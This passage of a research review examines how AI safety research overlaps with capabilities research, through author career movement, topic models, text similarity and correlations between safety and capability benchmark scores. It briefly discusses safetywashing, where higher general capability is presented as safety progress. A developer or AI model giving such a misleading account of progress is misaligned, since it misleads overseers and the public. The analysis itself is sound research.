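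Aleta, Meloni and colleagues (2019), in *Explore with caution*, built a transition matrix for physics from 270,781 papers that 181,409 authors published in American Physical Society journals between 1980 and 2006. They compared the subject codes each author used in their first and last active years. With about 70 narrow categories, the most common result was an almost complete change of topic, but most authors stayed in the same category when there were only ten broad ones. Similarly, a researcher who goes from adversarial robustness to interpretability changes subdomain but stays within safety.

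Their data also suggest that a change in definitions can look like movement between fields. Authors in one category seemed to move unusually often, probably because the classification dropped its code in 1995 and everyone in it had to use another. Similarly, under the rules of *Whose Safety?*, someone who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models would seem to enter safety.

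Results also depend on which authors a study includes. Aleta and colleagues note that an earlier study of the same journals reached the opposite conclusion about how much physicists explore. That earlier study included only authors with at least 16 papers and measured careers in papers instead of years.

Li and colleagues took the 3,000 most prolific authors in each of five AI subfields and measured how much the mix of topics in their papers changed from one period to the next, with 0 meaning no change. The median was between 0.25 and 0.30 in every subfield. Safety was not one of the five, but a much lower score for safety authors on the same measure would suggest an unusually closed community. Any trend in switching among safety authors would also need to be compared with the trend across science, because *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues,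 2018) found that scientists in general switch more often than they used to.

### Affiliations and organisations in safety research

The study of 200 canonical safety papers found that authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which measures how much a network relies on someone as a connector. Most of these authors changed employers mid-career. The others include graduate students who took jobs at companies or non-profits after their first papers.

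The group above the 75th percentile must be smaller than a quarter of the network, because 60% of a quarter would already be 15% of all authors. This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. Anyone with only one paper in the collection scores zero, because all of that person's co-authors are linked to one another. If more than 75% of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the group above it is everyone with a positive score, at most about one author in six.

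That group would contain only people with at least two papers, and each additional paper is another chance to list a second affiliation. The writers say the pattern holds at any threshold, but the most central authors probably also have the most papers, so comparing authors with the same number of papers would be a fairer test. Every paper in the collection is about safety, so these careers show movement between universities, companies and non-profits, not between safety and capabilities work.

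The conference tracker provides indirect evidence of people entering safety from outside. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) did. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with these organisations, far too few to explain the drop. The list may also leave out some newer groups.

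Safety papers with no link to an organisation set up or funded to do safety research grew from four to 804. Their authors could be capabilities researchers who moved into safety, students starting their careers, or people whose existing work now fits the definition. The tracker doesn't follow individual researchers, so it can't distinguish between these groups. But the growth does show that most safety research now happens outside those organisations.

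### Where trainees go

Training programmes have the best data on individual careers. In 2024, the fellowship programme MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment or control research, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

MATS originally reported 7% but corrected this after removing two people outside the survey's scope and two who had answered late. Including the late answers would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS also published how these three described their jobs. One worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the main stage of training a model, another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there, and the third worked with safety startups at an incubator. Some members of company safety teams had ticked both safety and capabilities,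 so researchers themselves don't always separate the two.

About 85 alumni did not reply. If 10% of them worked on capabilities, the overall share of alumni doing so would be about 6%, four times the published figure. A commenter from MATS later gave a still higher estimate, writing that its alumni hold one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs. The comment was part of a debate below *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a staff member at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

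In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine safety fellowships and estimated that about 80% of the people were still in safety. Clay did not formally define safety work, and the profiles included current fellows, who are in safety almost by definition. In reply to a comment, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may work in policy or other jobs unrelated to capabilities research.

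A 2025 MATS survey with 123 replies is less useful here because its table doesn't separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs. In that table, MATS counts most respondents as working both at a safety organisation and at a leading AI company. MATS also warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer.

These figures suggest that most people who complete a safety fellowship stay in safety for at least a few years. They cover only people who had just chosen safety, so they probably understate how often established safety researchers leave. They also don't show how many fellows came from capabilities work.

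### What movement would mean

Researchers who move from safety to capabilities work could spread safety methods to capabilities teams. If they do, their capabilities papers should cite more safety work than their colleagues' papers on the same topics. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers were more likely to take up a topic if they had written with people active in it, even when their joint papers were about something else. This fits the idea that interests spread through contact, but the study could not rule out that similar people choose each other as co-authors and would have made the same switch anyway.

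Co-authorship on researchers' first safety papers can also show how they enter the field. Battiston and colleagues found that, on average across subfields, 82% of physicists wrote their first paper in a subfield with someone who had already published there. A similar share among capabilities researchers entering safety would mean that they join through the existing community, while a much lower share would suggest that they take up safety topics on their own.

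Safety programmes may also train staff for capabilities teams. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post used invented numbers to argue that this might be acceptable. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that adds 500 to each improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the ratio can improve while capabilities research speeds up, and a headcount gives every researcher equal weight. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could all loosely be called products of earlier efforts to recruit people worried about AI risk. A few founders may matter more than hundreds of other researchers who move to capabilities work. It is unclear how many trainees would have gone into capabilities anyway, and Clay lists the fellowships' causal effect as an open question.

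The simplest explanation for movement between safety and capabilities work is that both need the same skills. One MATS respondent had left a job as a machine learning engineer to take part. Another was about to join a safety team at Anthropic and expected to gain experience in both safety research and large-scale engineering. If shared skills explain most of the movement, researchers should move between safety and language modelling about as readily as they move between language modelling and other specialties that use the same tools.

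The tracker's classified papers would be enough to build a first transition matrix and compare safety with those specialties. The matrix would still omit transfers within companies, and finding them would require personnel records or detailed job histories.

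## Topic models and text similarity

Text analysis compares what papers discuss, regardless of who wrote them or what they cite. If safety papers have subjects of their own, an algorithm given only their titles and abstracts should group them together. No published study seems to have tried this on safety papers and a matched set of capabilities papers. The closest studies compare alignment papers with the papers they cite, or safety papers with ethics papers.

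### How a topic model sorts papers

*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) introduced the classic topic model, usually called LDA. LDA treats each paper as a bag of words, ignoring word order. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary.

LDA starts from an imaginary account of how people write papers. Each paper gets a mixture of topics, such as 70% reinforcement learning and 30% harmful content. To produce each word, the writer picks a topic at random from the mixture and then a word at random from that topic. The chance of a given word is therefore

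p(word) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | paper)

where the sum runs over all topics. If "reward" makes up 4% of the reinforcement learning topic and 0.1% of the harmful content topic, it should make up 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 2.8%, of the paper's words.

Topic models use a simplified account of writing, in which each word in a paper is drawn from one of a mixture of topics. Given only the words, the algorithm searches for the topics and mixtures that best explain them, and words that often appear in the same papers end up in the same topic. Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for describing word probabilities. A topic full of safety words is therefore only weak evidence that safety research is a separate field.

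LDA lets a paper belong to several topics, so it can count a paper as partly about reasoning and partly about harmful outputs, unlike the conference tracker, which gives each paper a single label. But LDA assumes that papers are interchangeable before it processes their words. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) points out that comparing groups of authors after fitting the model contradicts this assumption. That study instead sorted 494,311 AI papers into 150 topics using structural topic modelling, which lets a paper's mix of topics depend on known facts about the paper. A study of safety could use the safety label as one of those facts, although the sorting would then not be independent of the label.

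Newer methods start from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. A popular one is *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022), which uses a language model to turn each document into an embedding, typically with several hundred numbers. The UMAP algorithm then compresses these into a few, because distances between points are hard to tell apart in many dimensions. Finally, the HDBSCAN algorithm finds regions where documents are densely packed, makes each region a topic, and leaves the remaining documents as outliers.

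BERTopic then describes each topic by its most characteristic words. It scores a word by

count in the cluster × log(1 + A / count in all clusters)

where A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. "Model" appears 200 times in one cluster and 2,000 times overall, so it scores 200 × log(6), or about 358. "Jailbreak" appears only 140 times in the cluster but 150 times overall, so it scores about 590 and ranks higher.

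BERTopic assigns each document to one topic, which Grootendorst lists as a weakness. LDA is better in this respect for papers that belong to both safety and capabilities, though it ignores context.

### What the analyst chooses

With LDA, the analyst sets the number of topics in advance. BERTopic determines the number from the data and the minimum cluster size, and the analyst can merge topics afterwards. If all of machine learning were divided into ten topics, most recent safety papers would probably fall into a large topic on language models. With 150 topics, jailbreaking would probably get its own, but so would many other specialties. Finding a safety topic is therefore informative only if specialties of similar size don't get their own topics at the same setting.

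Analysts often choose the number of topics using scores such as coherence, which measures whether a topic's top words tend to occur together. Grootendorst calls such scores proxies for what is essentially a subjective evaluation. Someone also has to name the topics, usually after reading their top words.

Cleaning the text can matter just as much. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) kept only nouns, verbs and adverbs before it modelled topics. That may have suited its purpose, but a study of safety that did the same would lose adjectives such as "adversarial", "harmful", "robust" and "interpretable".

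*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) provides a check on how well topics pick out alignment research. Dönmez and Falenska found 1,089 language-processing papers with at least two alignment-related keywords in their abstracts and used BERTopic to sort them into 20 clusters. They then removed clusters that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or code generation, which left 790 papers. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of these papers and judged that only 497, or 63%, were about alignment. Some irrelevant papers were bound to remain because clusters were removed cautiously, but the result shows that a plausible topic can contain many papers from outside the field.

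### Similar texts and distinctive words

Embeddings can also measure directly how alike two papers are. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the embeddings as arrows. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. The maximum is 1, when the arrows point the same way.

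A single cosine value means little without a baseline, because almost all machine learning abstracts mention models, training and data, so even unrelated papers look somewhat alike. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) had the same problem when matching topics in financial news to categories of AI risk, since both used the general vocabulary of AI risk. It therefore measured how far each similarity exceeded what words of matching frequency would give.

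Papers with similar texts can belong to different lines of research. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) used citations to divide 3.58 million papers into broad sub-fields and narrow research agendas. Yoo then used embeddings to find each paper's ten nearest neighbours in a sample of 1.6 million. Depending on the embedding model, 45–52% of the neighbours shared the paper's sub-field, but only 15–21% shared its agenda. In computer science, the figures were 54–58% and 23–28%.

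Part of that drop occurred because many papers didn't have ten others from the same agenda in the sample. Agendas with more than one paper had 19 on average, and the sample included fewer than half of all the papers. The nearest neighbour is a fairer test, and it shared the paper's agenda only 36–44% of the time. Even if a safety paper's nearest neighbour is a capabilities paper, the two may be building on different work.

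Researchers often use log-odds ratios to find which words distinguish two groups of papers. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other words, and the log-odds ratio is the difference between the logarithms of its odds in the two groups. The usual version comes from *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a study of the language of political conflict. This version adds a small constant to every count, so that a word missing from one group doesn't give an infinite ratio, and divides the result by its standard deviation.

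Suppose a set of safety abstracts and a set of capabilities abstracts each contain 100,000 words. "Harmful" appears 300 times in the safety set and 30 times in the capabilities set. "Wireheading", which is when an AI system tampers with its own reward signal, appears three times in the safety set and never in the capabilities set.

| Word | Safety | Capabilities | Log-odds ratio | Ratio / standard deviation |
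|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 300 | 30 | 2.3 | 12.0 |
| Wireheading | 3 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With a constant of 0.1, "wireheading" has a higher ratio than "harmful", but its three appearances could easily be chance. Dividing by the standard deviation puts "harmful" far ahead. Comparing any two groups will turn up some distinctive words, so a list of them can describe a difference but can't show that it is large.

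### Alignment research in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues made the first large text map of the field in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). Their dataset has about 54 million words and includes blogs, books, wikis and interview transcripts. They built the map from the two largest sources: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated site for alignment researchers) and 707 arXiv papers. They took the papers from existing bibliographies and a newsletter, and added others they knew of.

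They embedded each paper's title and abstract with a model called SPECTER. If a forum post had no abstract, they used its first few paragraphs instead. They chose to group the embeddings into five clusters using k-means, which places five centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. They looked at who wrote most in each cluster before naming it.

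| Cluster | Articles | Subject | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Alignment Forum |
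| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and keeping systems from acting against it | Alignment Forum |

The five clusters add up to 3,201 articles, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers from the two sources. Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference. They acknowledge that choosing five clusters was partly subjective, and that texts in the same cluster don't necessarily share a method or research agenda.

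The map suggests that applied alignment research was already close to ordinary machine learning. The most prolific authors in the agent alignment cluster were S. Levine, with 55 articles, and P. Abbeel, with 34, both known mainly for robot learning. Frequent words in the tool alignment cluster included "training", "dataset", "performance" and "accuracy". The foundations cluster looked more like a field of its own, but its texts were mostly forum posts, so some of its distance from the applied clusters may be due to the difference in format.

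The balance of subjects has since changed. *Whose Safety?* counted conference papers and found that agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Its share fell because the rest of safety research grew enormously, while the number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight. Robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. The count leaves out forums, where theoretical work may be doing better.

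#### What the classifier could tell apart

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that these cited. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a paper's embedding by a weight and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen alignment paper would score higher than a randomly chosen cited paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation 100%. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off would sort about 68% of each group correctly. The two groups' scores overlap a lot, although Kirchner and colleagues call the classifier's performance good.

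The classifier did much better on easier cases. It reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, and it accepted Alignment Forum posts even though its training data included none. Kirchner and colleagues then applied it to arXiv's AI section and added to their dataset the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%, more than six times the original number of alignment papers. They don't report how many of the additions were about alignment.

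The figure of 0.75 doesn't measure how far alignment research was from capabilities research. The papers that alignment researchers cited are probably closer to alignment than AI research in general is. SPECTER was also trained to give similar embeddings to papers that cite each other, which would tend to make the two groups look alike. On the other hand, cited papers are usually older than the papers that cite them. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the embeddings partly reflected publication dates, so the classifier could have labelled some papers correctly based on their age.

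Even a much higher AUC would show only that the two groups differ in some consistent way. A classifier could probably tell speech recognition papers from computer vision papers almost perfectly, though both are capabilities research. It could also separate safety papers from capabilities papers by recognising a few narrow subjects, or a habit such as mentioning risk in the first sentence. A low AUC would be more informative, because it would mean the embeddings held little that a simple classifier could use to separate the groups.

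### Safety and ethics papers compared

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, published in March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety had no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 research organisations and from individual researchers.

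The distinctive terms in ethics papers concern disparity, injustice, facial recognition and participation, while those in safety papers concern reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks, robustness and backdoors. "Catastrophic" is also distinctive of safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh link it to catastrophic risks from AI, but some uses may instead refer to "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. Catastrophic forgetting is a standard problem in continual learning, which is also on the list of distinctive safety terms.

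Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried topic models too, but found them too coarse to compare particular risks and remedies. One of them therefore read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. They highlight seven problems that both fields study:

- lack of interpretability
- wrongly specified requirements and capabilities
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
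- weak governance
- lack of transparency about data
- changes in data after training
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often study the same subject for different purposes. Ethics researchers study explanations mainly so that people can understand and challenge automated decisions, while safety researchers want to monitor and control what a model does. A topic model that put both kinds of work in a single interpretability topic would identify their shared subject correctly but would not show this difference in purpose.

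The categories also suggest that many of the safety papers are ordinary machine learning research. The annotator assigned "suboptimal modeling choices", the most common safety risk, 282 times and "risks from low system performance" 114 times. The examples cited include *Consistency Models*, which is about generating images faster, and *OpenChat*, which is about training open chatbots on data of mixed quality. Many papers of this kind would fit just as well in a capabilities corpus, so part of the distance between these safety papers and ethics papers reflects the general difference between machine learning and ethics.

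#### Growing more alike

To see whether safety and ethics research were converging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh embedded every paper and calculated the average cosine similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year. This similarity rose over time. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of all ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average embedding of all safety papers. Safety papers moved towards the ethics average, but ethics papers did not move towards the safety average in the same way.

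They caution that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, which would raise similarity even if the subjects stayed the same. But uniform prose should affect both groups, so the one-sided movement is some evidence that this doesn't explain the whole pattern. A shift to language models could also produce it. Older safety papers were often about reinforcement learning agents in simulated environments, which ethicists rarely study, while both fields now study chatbots that millions of people use.

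The study has no third group for comparison, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. If safety papers moved towards language modelling papers just as fast as towards ethics papers, they were following the rest of AI research. If they moved only towards ethics papers, convergence between the two fields would be a better explanation. Neither result would show that safety and ethics researchers had started working together, since Roytburg and Miller found that they still coauthor mostly within their own field.

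### The same words for different purposes

Text analysis is good at identifying a paper's topic but poor at identifying its purpose. Suppose two teams use RLHF to improve a chatbot, one to make it refuse dangerous requests and the other to make customers like it more. Their abstracts could share nearly all their technical terms and so have very similar embeddings.

Human readers often have trouble with this too. Dönmez and Falenska had annotators record the aim of alignment in each of the 497 alignment papers, then kept 281 papers on the social side of alignment. The most frequent label among these was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't make the aim clear. In 75 of the 281, alignment meant optimising a model for preferences or similar objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They also compared the annotators' labels with ten topics from another topic model. The labels and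 topics broadly agreed, but sometimes differed because papers used the same keywords with different meanings or left out key terms.

A language model can identify some of a paper's stated purpose. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* used one to extract each paper's main research question from its title and abstract, then used a second program to classify whether the question concerned society. The researchers checked 200 of the extracted questions by hand. A similar program could classify whether a paper aims to prevent harm, improve performance, or both, but the results would still depend on how authors chose to present their work.

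Measuring the similarity of papers' text can miss their effects on models. An abstract may report that a method made a model more truthful without mentioning that it also improved the model's general capabilities. Detecting that improvement requires test results for the model.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would add capabilities papers to the comparison, matching each safety paper with capabilities papers from the same conference and year. Researchers would then calculate the average similarity between two safety papers, between two capabilities papers, and between one of each. If the labels made no difference, the three averages would be about equal. How far the mean of the first two exceeds the third measures how separate the groups are.

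The same calculation for computer vision would show what a normal gap looks like. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Average cosine similarity | Safety and the rest | Vision and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers from the specialty | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Two papers from the rest | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| One paper from each | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gap | 0.055 | 0.145 |

With these numbers, safety would be a coherent specialty within machine learning, but a less distinct one than vision. Safety papers resemble each other much more than they resemble capabilities papers (0.40 against 0.27), but the corresponding gap for vision is more than twice as large. The gap for safety alone would not establish a separate field, since a safety paper is also slightly closer to a typical capabilities paper than two capabilities papers are to each other. Capabilities papers differ that much because they cover topics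 as varied as robotics and speech.

Shuffling the safety and capabilities labels among papers from the same conference and year would show how large a gap could arise by chance. Matching by year would also remove much of the effect of AI writing tools, provided safety and capabilities researchers use them about equally. Matching by conference matters because conferences have their own subjects and styles. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared papers from ICML and NeurIPS with 579,973 general machine learning papers and found limited similarity between the two groups even before deep learning took off. Safety papers from the main conferences would therefore look distinctive beside a general collection, whatever their subject.

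*Persistence Paradox* also shows that the calculation is practical. It made yearly embeddings of all these papers and found that ICML and NeurIPS moved closer to ICLR, a conference founded around deep learning, while other machine learning research drifted away. But it represented each group by the 500 papers nearest its centre, which leaves out the borderline papers and makes groups look more distinct. A study of safety and capabilities should keep the borderline papers, because they are the ones in dispute.

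The conference tracker's labels come from the same titles and abstracts that this test uses, so relying on them would make the test partly circular. Labels based on authors' organisations would be safer. The test should also be repeated with only language-modelling papers as the capabilities group, since language modelling is probably the area of capabilities research closest to safety.

A classifier could then test whether the different parts of safety research have anything in common. Researchers would train it to separate safety papers from capabilities papers, leaving out interpretability papers, and then check whether it classified those as safety. If it did, the safety subdomains would share some language beyond their individual subjects. If it didn't, "safety" might be a name for several specialties that each resemble a different part of machine learning more than they resemble one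 another.

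## Shared benchmarks and the correlation between safety and capability scores

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Researchers' choice of benchmarks is evidence of which community they belong to, and models' scores are evidence of whether safety rises with general ability. In the main study of these scores, Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate strongly with general capability. Their results support this conclusion for the models they tested in 2024, but are much weaker evidence about the research behind the benchmarks.

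### Who uses whose benchmarks

To measure how much two groups share benchmarks, researchers link papers to the datasets they use and record who made each dataset. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues did this for machine learning tasks such as image generation and face recognition. They took their data from Papers With Code, a catalogue maintained by volunteers and Facebook's AI laboratory. They distinguished the task a dataset was designed for, its origin task, from the tasks others use it for, its destination tasks. For example, the image collection ImageNet began as a test of recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to test image generation.

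For 133 tasks, Koch and colleagues calculated the share of papers that use datasets from other tasks (the adoption proportion) and the share of a task's datasets that its own researchers made (the creation proportion). They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers use all datasets equally and close to 1 when nearly all papers use the same one.

The adoption and creation proportions can both be high. Suppose researchers on one task have made four datasets and borrowed a fifth. Of their 100 papers, 80 use the borrowed dataset and five use each of the others. The creation proportion is 4/5 and the adoption proportion is 80/100, so both are 80%. The Gini coefficient is 0.75.

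Real tasks have a milder version of this pattern. In the median task, researchers had made 62.5% of the datasets themselves but used borrowed ones 57.8% of the time. The median share of use that went to borrowed datasets was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in natural language processing. By 2020 the median Gini coefficient was 0.60.

No published study seems to have done this for safety and capabilities research, but each field clearly uses benchmarks made for the other. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was intended for experiments on scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the hardest 198 GPQA questions as a standard test of frontier models. Oversight researchers have made heavy use of QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

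Two fields can share benchmarks and still be separate. Only 7.49% of the image generation papers in Koch and colleagues' data used datasets made for image generation, yet generating images and recognising objects are plainly different tasks. Safety researchers may also run a capability benchmark just to check that their method has not made the model less capable. A study would therefore need to record whether each paper used a benchmark for its main result or only for such a check.

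It would also need new data. Coursera reports that Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, although its data remain public. Three quarters of the safety papers in the conference tracker date from 2025 and 2026, so the Papers With Code data would not include most of them.

### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores rather than which benchmarks researchers chose for their papers. They were worried about safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. Adam Scholl proposed the term in a 2022 forum post, by analogy with greenwashing. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as safety progress. Researchers who apply for safety grants have a similar incentive.

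The calculation starts with the benchmark matrix, a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 open chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

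They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its standardised scores multiplied by those weights and added up:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

where B is the standardised matrix and PC₁ is the list of weights. For the chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks.

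The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by their scores on a safety benchmark, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation. They first reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always means a safer model.

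Here is an invented example with five models, three capability benchmarks and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Reading | Capabilities score | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 60 | −2.04 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 70 | −1.24 | 42 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 65 | −0.38 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 80 | 1.61 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 75 | 2.06 | 60 | 40 |

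Model A's knowledge score of 40 is 20 points below the mean of 60, and the standard deviation is 14.1, so its standardised score is −1.41. Its standardised scores for maths and reading are −0.71 and −1.41. The weights of the first principal component are 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, which gives model A a capabilities score of

0.62 × (−1.41) + 0.57 × (−0.71) + 0.54 × (−1.41) = −2.04.

On safety test X, only models B and C swap places compared with the capabilities ranking, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. On safety test Y, Σd² is 30 and the correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.50. Ren and colleagues would write these as 90% and −50%. A correlation of 90% means that one ranking accounts for 81% (0.90²) of the variation in the other, not that 90% of the test measures capability.

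A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that summarises the paper, asked why the capability benchmarks were not just averaged. The co-author adamk replied that principal components give more weight to benchmarks that better discriminate between models, but expected an average to give very similar results. However, standardised benchmarks all have the same variance, so the weights depend on how strongly each benchmark correlates with the others. In the example, knowledge has the highest weight because it correlates most strongly with the other two benchmarks. A plain average would rank the five models in the same order.

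Ren and colleagues also calculated a compute correlation for each safety benchmark, with training compute in place of the capabilities score. They had compute estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

### Results for 26 chat models in 2024

The table gives some of the main results. All the models are far weaker than today's, and adamk did not claim that the correlations would hold in more capable models.

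| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
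| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Group differences in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes common in the United States | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous) | Bias when the facts don't settle the answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
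| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. As an example of a high correlation, they report that the 12 capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They also cite an 81.5% correlation between scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

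The 67.5% is too low a yardstick, because it compares single benchmarks with each other, while the capabilities correlation compares a single benchmark with a combination of 12. A combined score averages out the quirks of its parts, so it correlates more strongly with almost everything. If a thirteenth capability benchmark correlated at 0.675 with each of the 12, its correlation with their sum would be about

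(12 × 0.675) / √(12 + 132 × 0.675) = 0.81

where 132 is the number of ordered pairs among the 12. By this rough standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA behave exactly like another capability benchmark, QuALITY does so even more, and MT-Bench and GPQA come close.

Chatbot Arena's correlation with the capabilities score is only 62.1%, but the correlation for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is 61.5%, even though MATH is one of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate that score. A middling correlation is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark measures something other than capabilities.

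The sample is also small. If the 26 models were independent, a 95% confidence interval around Discrim-Eval's 33.2% would run from about −6% to 64%, and one around MT-Bench's 78.7% from about 57% to 90%. The true uncertainty is greater because eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen1.5 and so are not independent. The sample is large enough to distinguish QuALITY's correlation from CrowS-Pairs's, but not correlations of, say, 35% and 45%.

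The wide range of model sizes probably also raises the positive correlations. The models have between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, and the smallest can barely answer many of the questions. Among models of similar ability, other differences, such as how developers trained them to refuse requests, would account for more of the variation in safety scores.

#### Similar names, different results

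Tests of the same safety property can correlate very differently with capability. BBQ, for example, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. The correlation was −37.3% on questions that don't give enough information to answer, and 76.8% on questions that do, which makes them a test of reading comprehension. BBQ included the second kind only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

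Tests of resistance to attacks also differ in how their scores correlate with capability scores. ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool older models, had a correlation of 81.5%. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%. In computer vision, the correlation was 97.9% for naturally occurring images that are hard to classify and −41.8% for images that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes.

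Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments about whether a topic belongs to safety are a poor guide to these correlations, and that researchers have to measure them. They tentatively distinguish tests of knowledge from tests of behavior, but warn against relying on this distinction without testing it. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, and that knowledge grows with ability, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave.

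#### Two measures of calibration

The clearest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures, the Brier score and root mean squared (RMS) calibration error. Lower is better for both.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It has two parts:

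Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p × (1 − p)

where c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part is the squared calibration error. The second, called refinement, depends only on accuracy and shrinks as the model approaches being always right. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first part alone.

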